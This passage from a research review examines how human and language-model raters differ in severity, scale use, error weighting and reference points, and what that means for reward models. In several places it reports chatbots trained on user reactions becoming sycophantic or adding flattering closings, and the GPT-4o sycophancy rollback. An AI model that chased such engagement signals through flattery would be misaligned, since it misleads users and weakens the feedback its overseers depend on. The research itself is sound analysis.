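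Jackson and colleagues argue that some of this disagreement is informative, since one supervisor may know a manager from client meetings and another from logistics. If between a third and two fifths of the systematic rater variance reflected such real differences, the reliability of the overall ratings would rise from 0.50 to as much as 0.69. They took those proportions from research on assessment centres, where candidates complete several exercises, so the increase is a projection. It is still a reason not to remove all rater-dependent variation from the scores.

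Job ratings may also be a poor guide to how paid raters score text. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that large testing companies train and calibrate big pools of raters, some of whom make a career of it, and that at least one study of such pools found that large rater effects were not widespread. AI developers often hire raters from crowdsourcing sites or experts for short projects. When raters are fewer and less practised, a few unusual ones can affect the results more.

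### Correcting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

To see whether severity matters for AI systems, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the paper calls policies. Most were language models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another took the first three sentences of each article. The raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7, and the data contain 6,312 ratings.

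Agreement between raters was modest. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. Raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but most raters gave 7 so often that much of this agreement could have arisen by chance. Raters 4, 10 and 12 gave 7 less often, and they were also severe in the Rasch analysis. Rater 10 also stayed near the middle of the scale. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were lenient.

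Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the systems in three ways. By average score, the best language model was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries. A smaller model trained on summaries of the same kind of news came next, followed by a model trained with human feedback. The human-feedback model rose to second when they used a statistical model of the scores with no terms for raters. When they included each rater's severity and thresholds, this human-feedback model and a second one overtook every other system and the human-written summaries. They conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

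The analysis doesn't give this conclusion enough support. Part of the change appeared when the researchers replaced averages with a statistical model, before they corrected for raters. More seriously, they fitted the model separately for each of the 19 systems. They tried including the system as another facet, but could not estimate that model.

Separate fits may have different zero points. Suppose two systems both have a quality of 1, but the raters of one have an average severity of 0.5 and the raters of the other −0.5. If each fit centres its own raters' severity at zero, the estimated qualities are 0.5 and 1.5, and the system with the stricter raters still looks one logit worse. If each fit instead centres quality at zero, the systems cannot be compared. The paper does not state which rule it used or how it linked the 19 scales.

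If different panels rated different systems, the separate scales may not be comparable. This problem would be smaller if the same people had rated every system in the same proportions, and the paper reports that this was nearly so, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on. But then a strict rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, so there was little severity to correct, and it could hardly explain why one system overtook another.

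Many summaries had only one rater, which also makes the estimates fragile. A low score from a single person can mean that the summary is poor or that the rater is strict, and only that person's other scores can help to tell which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish consider the overlap between raters sufficient, partly because different raters scored different summaries of the same article. In an analysis of a single system, however, each article contributes only one summary, so as many as 15 raters are connected only by the summaries that two or more of them scored. There are 371 of these in total, or about 20 per system. The analysis could avoid this problem by assuming that all raters received equally good summaries, but the paper does not test that assumption.

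It would be more convincing to fit one model to all the summaries, with a single severity for each rater, and then average the estimated qualities of each system's summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish themselves call their results a proof of concept.

The ratings show fairly clearly that trained raters with the same written rubric used a seven-point scale in different ways. They do not show that severity distorted a reward model. OpenAI collected these scores to evaluate finished systems, and the news articles were not part of the reward model's training data, which consisted of comparisons between summaries.

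### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to rate text, partly because they are cheaper than people. These automated raters also differ in severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with human raters. They started from a dataset of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. The people had answered ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol used these answers to set fixed values for the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question. They then had the models answer the same questions about 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings.

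The models' ratings were tied to the human scale, so their severities are comparable. In this study, a severe rater is one who is reluctant to call something hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with values from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This difference of 1.09 logits means that, for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times those of GPT-5.4. Across a larger group of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability test tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

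A model's overall severity did not fully predict its ratings. The models were more likely than expected to apply the general label of hate speech, but mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. They also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted. As with the rater who is harsher on medical answers, the scores alone do not explain these differences. Severity also changed with the layout of the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became clearly less likely to choose answers that rated a comment as more hateful. For the most affected model, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a higher rating fell by almost half.

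On a scale that works, each threshold should be at a higher level of hatefulness than the one before. The models' thresholds were out of order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, so at least one of the middle answers was not the most likely one at any level of hatefulness. This problem did not show up in the agreement statistics, and on the violence question the models agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that corrects for chance) of 0.758.

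Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the existing human scores and the strictest 189 points below them. This spread of 219 points equals 2.72 logits. Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the scores, real differences between essays on the same topic for 56.7%, and disagreement about particular essays for 14.3%.

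The usual check on an automated rater is its correlation with human scores, which does not measure severity. All twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose between them on that statistic could unknowingly get a lenient rater or a very strict one.

Sunkavalli also had 11 of the models score 1,400 English essays from four sets. Two trained people had already marked each essay. The two people's averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will usually have a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models. The order of the models from lenient to strict barely changed when Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, but it changed considerably with reworded English ones.

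A new version of a model can also be stricter or more lenient than the previous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a developer switches versions while collecting scores, the dataset will contain scores from two raters with similar names but different severity.

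Sunkavalli also found some evidence of unequal scale use. On the Brazilian essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below, the pattern Chloe's habit would produce. Part of this gap would appear even if the models used the full scale, because an essay with a very high human score probably had some luck with its marker, and a second score will tend to be lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the models with the other person's. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and on the fourth they exaggerated the differences between essays. Scale use therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the rater.

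Even a perfect correction for severity would not make automated raters interchangeable with people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to eight people and to 17 small, openly available language models that had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. They compared the two sets of results mainly by correlation, which does not require a common zero point. With severity removed, the rank correlation between the human and automated estimates of quality was only 0.37, though it rose to 0.69 when they kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models. After the correction, the models' scores remained hardest to predict for factual consistency with the article, while the people's scores remained hardest to predict for coherence.

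## Raters who mark errors and raters who mark strengths

Ben marks only errors, so he gives a correct but bare answer the same score as a correct and well-explained one. Correcting his scores for severity or scale use cannot recover his preference for the second. Raters can focus on errors in two ways. Some give feedback only when something is wrong, so their silence means approval. Others, like Ben, score everything but let errors count for more than strengths.

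### What silence means

Research on what a trainer's silence means began with people training simple virtual agents. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people teach an animated dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers told the trainers what the dog should learn, so differences in feedback did not come from differences in what the trainers wanted.

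Loftin and colleagues called these habits implicit feedback strategies, and distinguished four kinds of trainer:

- Balanced trainers usually reward correct moves and punish wrong ones.
- Reward-focused trainers usually reward correct moves and do nothing after wrong ones.
- Punishment-focused trainers usually do nothing after correct moves and punish wrong ones.
- Inactive trainers rarely give any feedback.

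Their model has three parameters. The error rate ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges a move. The other two are the chances that the trainer stays silent after a move they believe to be correct (μ+) or wrong (μ−). Since the trainer may be mistaken, both appear in each probability of silence:

P(silence after a correct move) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence after a wrong move) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

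A reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 stays silent with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a correct move and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after a wrong one. Swapping μ+ and μ− gives a punishment-focused trainer, who stays silent with probability 0.86 after a correct move and 0.14 after a wrong one.

| Trainer | Move | Reward | Punishment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
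| Reward-focused | Correct | 85.5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Reward-focused | Wrong | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| Punishment-focused | Correct | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| Punishment-focused | Wrong | 0.5% | 85.5% | 14% |
| Balanced (μ+ = μ− = 0.1) | Correct | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Balanced (μ+ = μ− = 0.1) | Wrong | 4.5% | 85.5% | 10% |

A reward is 19 times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one, whichever strategy the trainer follows. Only the meaning of silence depends on the strategy. A reward-focused trainer is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong move as after a correct one, and the reverse holds for a punishment-focused trainer. A balanced trainer's silence carries no information about whether the move was correct.

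Many learning algorithms treat a reward as +1, a punishment as −1 and silence as 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a zero is ambiguous, because it is better than a punishment but worse than a reward the learner might have got for another move.

### Which strategies trainers used

In two studies with volunteers, Loftin and colleagues classified each training session by whether the trainer gave feedback after more than half of the correct moves and whether they did so after more than half of the wrong ones. They found 125 reward-focused sessions, 93 balanced, six punishment-focused and three inactive. An earlier paper, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, gives the same figures as numbers of participants, but only 105 people completed any sessions, so these must be numbers of sessions.

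The researchers had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training groups, where many people reward good behaviour and avoid punishment. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, trainers were balanced in 446 of 519 sessions, reward-focused in 59 and punishment-focused in four. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference.

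Strategies were fairly stable within a session. In the first volunteer study, the trainer used the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. One trainer said they began punishing mistakes once the dog had learned the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) note in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that trainers may also stop rewarding a move that the learner already makes reliably. In that case, their feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour.

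### Learning from silence with SABL and I-SABL

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on their model. The first, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), must be given the trainer's strategy in advance. For each position of the rat, it starts by assigning each of the four directions a 25% chance of being correct. The dog takes the most probable direction and the trainer responds. SABL then multiplies each direction's probability by the chance of that response if that direction were correct, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

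Suppose the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. If the trainer is reward-focused, the chance that left was correct falls from 25% to 5%. If the trainer is punishment-focused, it rises to 67%. With a balanced trainer it stays at 25%.

The second algorithm, I-SABL, infers the strategy. It chooses the direction with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where the counts are those for that direction and that position of the rat. For a known strategy, α is the logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε and β is the logarithm of P(silence after a correct move)/P(silence after a wrong move). With the figures above, α is 2.94, and β is −1.82 for the reward-focused trainer and 1.82 for the punishment-focused one. A move that has received one reward and two silences therefore scores −0.7 with the first trainer and 6.6 with the second.

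The trainer's strategy is unknown, so I-SABL averages over all values of μ+ and μ−, giving more weight to those that fit the feedback so far. It then chooses the best directions, recalculates the weights and repeats until the choices stop changing. This works because rewards and punishments soon show which direction is correct in some positions, and I-SABL can infer the strategy from the trainer's silences in those positions.

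In the first volunteer study, the dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with an algorithm that averaged rewards and punishments and ignored silence, and 19% with one that treated silence as zero. SABL's advantage must come from something other than interpreting silence, because the researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, which makes it ignore silence too. One difference is that SABL used only the last signal after each move, so trainers could correct a mistake.

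The second study tests the inference directly. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and in 23% with SABL, which again assumed a balanced trainer. Only 26 people completed the study, and about three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, which is where I-SABL helps most. The gain would probably be smaller with Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly used a balanced strategy.

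Loftin and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong strategy. They simulated trainers who taught an agent to move around a grid, and counted the steps before the agent identified the right behaviour.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming reward-focused | SABL, assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
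| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time with trainers who were not balanced, and interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning. I-SABL always performed nearly as well as the version that was given the trainer's strategy. But the simulated trainers followed the model's equations, so these results do not show how well I-SABL works with people who break its assumptions.

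### Silence from chatbot users

Chatbot users can usually rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but most do neither. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot, which about 0.1% of its messages received. They labelled a message 1 if a user had reacted and 0 otherwise. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on this reward got 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, but scored somewhat lower on the researchers' measures of helpfulness and safety. Optimizing too strongly for the reactions produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

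A model trained in this way estimates the chance of a reaction:

P(reaction) = P(user is pleased) × P(reaction, if pleased)

The predicted chance of a positive reaction is a good guide to quality only if pleased users react equally often to every kind of answer. Suppose a factual answer pleases 90% of users and one in 2,000 of those reacts, while a personal letter pleases 50% and one in 250 of those reacts. The reward model would score the factual answer at 0.045% and the letter at 0.2%. Han and colleagues found that reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations. They also found that the reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal.

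*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems in a chatbot that people use for role-play and other purposes. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on this feedback favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative feedback differed so much between uses that the reward model could score an answer by recognizing the type of conversation. The developers decided not to optimize the chatbot directly for these signals but still used them to help rank candidate answers.

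In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively agreeable. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that together weakened its main reward signal, and thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift. It does not report how much the ratings contributed.

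In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate whether a user likes an answer from whether the user would act on liking it. Their method, ImplicitRM, uses actions such as copying an answer as feedback. It trains an estimator for each of the two and uses both to interpret each answer that nobody copied.

For instance, if the estimated chance of a user liking an answer is 80% and the chance of acting on that is 25%, users should copy the answer 20% of the time, and there is a 75% chance that a user who doesn't copy it still liked it. If the two estimates are swapped, the expected copying rate is still 20%, but the chance that a user who doesn't copy the answer liked it is only 6%. The copying rate therefore can't be used to tell which pair of estimates is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training objective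 is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but getting them right is the hard part. They tested the method on existing datasets after simulating which answers would get a reaction. ImplicitRM also predicts the inclination to react from the prompt and the answer, so unlike I-SABL it doesn't learn the habits of individual people.

Thumbs-down data add information but do not remove the problem. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. These counts could arise if 800 answers were good and users responded to 2.5% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. They could also arise if only 400 were good and users responded to 5% of each group.

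*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) makes the same point formally and corrects for the bias using prior knowledge of how readily users respond. In a simulation that treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, the corrected estimate was 4 to 13 percentage points off, while the plain share of positive feedback was 25 to 43 points off. Versions of the estimate without the prior knowledge were 22 to 33 points off. Morandi and Viswanathan believe developers can get this knowledge from how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them, but both are the same in the two cases above. A developer would need other evidence, such as a survey of a random sample of silent users.

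I-SABL could avoid this problem because the same trainer judged the same few situations many times, but a chatbot user typically judges an answer once, if at all. One remedy is to tell people what their silence will mean. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cederborg and others showed in 2015 that instructions can change what silence means, provided the learner interprets it accordingly.

Developers can also look for other signs of approval. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 people as they read answers, and used them to raise a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. A user's next message is a weaker sign. In conversations that *WildReward* (2026) analyses, about 86% of neutral follow-up messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and some clearly negative ones were complaints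 about correct refusals.

### Different weights for errors and strengths

Even raters who score every answer may give errors and strengths different weights. Let G_i be the number of strengths in response i and E_i the number of errors. A rater's overall score can then take the form

s_ij = b_j + v_j·G_i − w_j·E_i + error

where v_j is the number of points that rater j adds for a strength and w_j the number that rater j takes off for an error. Ben starts at 10, adds nothing for strengths and takes off three points per error. A fifth rater, Eva, starts at 2, adds two points per strength and ignores errors.

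Suppose both kinds of rater read two answers to a question about growing tomatoes. The long answer has four useful tips and two small errors, and the short one has one tip and no errors.

| | Long answer (4 strengths, 2 errors) | Short answer (1 strength, 0 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 − 3 × 2 = 4 | 10 |
| Eva | 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 | 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 |

Both raters notice the same strengths and errors but rank the answers in opposite orders. The long answer has three more strengths and two more errors, so a rater scores it higher when 3v_j is greater than 2w_j. Changing the offset b_j or multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't affect the order, so correcting for severity or scale use cannot reconcile Ben and Eva. Switching from scores to comparisons cannot reconcile them either if they apply the same rules when choosing between answers, and a pooled reward model will learn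 some mixture of their preferences.

A rater who gives more weight to errors and one who gives more weight to strengths will mostly agree if the answers with fewer errors also have more strengths. A dataset of such answers would hide the difference between the raters, which would appear when a developer starts comparing long, ambitious answers with short, safe ones.

### Are unequal weights compatible with shared values?

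Two raters who weight errors differently in their scores may still want the same chatbot. Suppose Ben and Eva both think an answer deserves 3 points, plus 1.5 for each strength, minus 1 for each error. By that standard, the long answer is worth 7 and the short one 4.5, so both would want a chatbot to give the long one. Ben may score the long answer lower only because an earlier job taught him that rating means finding faults.

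How much a person minds errors is an ordinary part of what they want from an AI system. If raters weight errors differently, that is therefore weaker evidence that they differ only in feedback strategy than a constant offset between their scores would be. A developer who equalized everyone's weights could erase a real disagreement about accuracy.

Differences in attention can also make raters' weights look different. If a rater takes off w points for each error they notice, and notices a share d of errors, an error lowers the score by d × w on average. Suppose two raters both take off three points for each error they notice, but one notices 90% of errors and the other 30%. Their apparent weights are 2.7 and 0.9, so the first seems to care three times as much about errors, although their values may be identical.

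### Which errors overall scores reflect

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used a regression to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowered people's overall quality scores. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs, most from language models of the time, for these errors. Another group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

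Six kinds of error affected scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller effects. Four other kinds, including harmful content and poor grammar, had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so this does not show that raters would ignore them.

The low weight on factual errors doesn't prove that raters care little about facts. Raters may have missed the errors, since checking a fact takes more work than recognizing a refusal. The annotators' error labels were also less reliable for factual errors than for refusals (chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 versus 0.94), and unreliable labels usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

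A second experiment supports the idea that raters missed errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write in a more or less assertive style, and checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). So a rater may appear tolerant of errors in confident answers because the confidence made the errors harder to notice.

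Asking about each error separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. The mismatch makes the answer irrelevant but adds no factual errors or self-contradictions, yet the crowdworkers reported more of both. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole answer and then found faults to match, which is the reverse of the weighted sum above.

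These results describe an average rater, because the researchers combined four annotations of each output before fitting the regression. They don't show how much individual raters' weights differ.

### Protocols that ask raters to mark errors

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have developed several ways to separate the errors a rater notices from the weight those errors receive. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. In direct assessment, raters give a single number. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each faulty passage and record the error's type and severity. In error span annotation (ESA), raters mark passages as minor or major errors, then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

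MQM removes differences in how raters weight errors by fixing the weights in advance. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the standard formula counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A translation with one major error, three minor ones and two punctuation errors gets 8.2 penalty points, whoever marked them. Raters can still disagree about whether an error is major or minor, which changes its weight fivefold. The formula also gives no credit for strengths, which in effect makes every rater follow a rule like Ben's. An elegant translation and a clumsy one both score zero if neither contains a marked error.

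ESA keeps both the error marks and the overall score, and the two can rank systems differently. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with three annotators for each translation, in which the Dubformer system came first on overall score with 75.9 and Claude 3.5 came second with 74.5, but Claude 3.5 came first on the weighted error count. The gap in overall scores is small and could be chance, but an overall score can also reflect strengths that the error marks don't capture. With enough data of this kind, a researcher could compare each rater's scores with their error marks and estimate personal weights.

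The annotators in that experiment marked mostly the same errors, with an overlap of 59%. Zouhar and colleagues tried to make marking more consistent by showing professional translators several translations of the same text at once. When the translators saw one translation at a time, two people's scores for it differed by 20.0 points on average, while two scores from the same person differed by 9.7. Much of the disagreement was therefore not momentary noise. Showing three translations together reduced the difference between people to 17.0 points. They suggest that seeing translations side by side helps raters find errors they would otherwise miss, but the translators marked fewer errors this way, 1.5 per passage compared with 1.9.

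In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 277 long chatbot answers from a small language model. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. By contrast, the trainers of the animated dog seldom punished without also rewarding. The task may explain much of this difference, because the trainers could easily recognize correct moves, while a long answer from a weak model gives a reader plenty to criticize.

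An unmarked passage is ambiguous here too. The annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages, although they agreed moderately on which of two answers was better (a kappa of 0.47). CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of overlap does not show disagreement, because the annotators weren't asked to mark everything and might endorse many of each other's marks. A method from translation could test this. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revise error marks that they or someone else made earlier. A rater who keeps someone else's mark probably overlooked the error the first time, while one who deletes it disagrees that it was an error.

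CH-Wang and colleagues avoided the need to interpret unmarked passages by having the language model rewrite each disliked passage in turn and training it to prefer each revised version to the one before. In comparisons judged by people, the resulting model scored 1634 on the Elo scale (a ranking system borrowed from chess), against 1465 for a model trained on the annotators' choices between whole answers. It still scored 1620 when both methods used the same number of training pairs. Marking passages as well as choosing between answers took annotators only 9% longer than choosing alone.

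## Absolute scores and relative judgments

Ana and Ben can score an answer without looking at any other, but Dev's score for an answer depends on the one he read before it. A rater's reference point is what the rater compares an answer with, and changing it can change the score even when the rater's opinion stays the same.

### Three reference points

Some raters score every response against a fixed standard, such as their idea of a passable answer. Others see two responses together and score each relative to the other. A rater who has worked with one system for months may instead praise an answer for being better than its usual output.

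If ref is the quality of the reference point, one simple rule covers all three on a scale from 0 to 10:

s_ij = 5 + (u_i − ref) + error

An answer as good as the reference gets a 5. Answer B from the running example, which is correct but bare and has a quality of 7, then gets these scores:

| What the rater compares answer B with | Quality of the reference | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed standard | 5 | 7 |
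| Answer A, shown beside it | 9 | 3 |
| Answer C, shown beside it | 3 | 9 |
| The usual answers of a weak system | 4 | 8 |
| The usual answers of the same system after more training | 8 | 4 |

In the formula, 5 − ref acts as an offset. A developer can estimate Ana's offset from her other scores because it stays the same, but 5 − ref changes with the screen or with the system. A rater who judges against the system's usual performance will seem to become stricter as the system improves.

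Such scores can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose a rater scores answer B when the system's usual quality is 3, then scores a better answer, A, some months later, when the usual quality is 8. B gets a 9 and A gets a 6, so a reward model fitted to both scores learns to score B higher.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people who train a learner judge it against its own past behaviour. Workers on Mechanical Turk taught a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step,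 the worker gave feedback on a slider labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all the workers judged the same first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
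| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the step if they had seen the dog do worse and to punish it otherwise. But they did not compare the dog only with its past behaviour, and probably also compared it with the route they were supposed to teach. If they had compared it only with the past, they would have scored the alright dog near zero in the third round, because its behaviour had not changed, and given the harshest feedback to a good dog that switched to the detour. The two dogs' scores did not differ significantly.

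MacGlashan and colleagues describe three useful training schemes that depend on the learner's current policy, meaning its present way of choosing actions:

- With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less and less as the learner adopts it.
- With differential feedback, the size of the reward or punishment matches how much the behaviour has improved or worsened.
- With policy shaping, the trainer praises an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better.

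Feedback follows all three patterns if it is proportional to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage is therefore how much better action a is than the learner's usual choice in s.

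For a chatbot that answers a single question, Q is the quality of an answer, V is the average quality of the answers the chatbot gives, and an answer's advantage is Q − V. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 9, 7 and 3. If the chatbot gives C 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, V is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2, so A has an advantage of 4.8 and B an advantage of 2.8. If training reverses the percentages, V rises to 7.8, A's advantage falls to 1.2, and B's falls to −0.8. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage would now punish answer B, which earned praise before.

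An algorithm that treats such feedback as a fixed reward can unlearn behavior it has been praised for. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an algorithm that treats each signal as a sample of a constant reward. They used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball and move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying until it fell below the estimate for moving forward. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The only trainer in the robot tests was a co-author, and the tests illustrate the problem without measuring how common it is.

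It is less clear whether people who rate text behave this way. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the finding for human trainers but does not treat it as established for other signals that depend on current behaviour. Raters of chatbot answers may also see responses from many systems in random order, so they have little chance to learn what is usual for any one system.

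Where the reference point moves, one remedy is to compare only judgments made close together. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had given continuous feedback to agents learning three video games. They expected people to reward exploration early on and punish it later. As evidence of such shifts, they report that the same person gave very different scores to similar behaviour, although random error would produce that too. Their method turns ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, into 45 comparisons and counts a difference of less than 5% of the scale as a tie. A slowly moving reference point hardly changes in five seconds, so it mostly cancels out. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons did better than models trained on the raw scores.

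### Ratings and choices for the same responses

If raters use a different reference point when they see two responses together, their choices may not match their separate scores. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, choosing one or calling them equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did both tasks. The researchers then converted the scores into choices and compared these with the choices made directly.

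| Ratings and choices for the same pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements involve a tie, and reversals are much rarer.

The human figures also do not isolate the effect of the format, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices, and any two groups would disagree to some extent. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the combined verdict of three others, the two matched 62.7% of the time, counting half a match if only one of them was a tie. By the same count, the ratings and choices in the table match 63.1% of the time. The format may still have had some effect, because combined verdicts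 should be steadier than one person's, but the data do not show how much.

GPT-3.5-Turbo provides a cleaner test because it gave both kinds of judgment. But some of its ties are artificial, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order.

People also scored two answers side by side from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these scores gave a different verdict from scores given separately. Direct choices differed from the separate scores about as often. An answer's score may therefore depend on the answer shown beside it, though ordinary disagreement could also explain this result.

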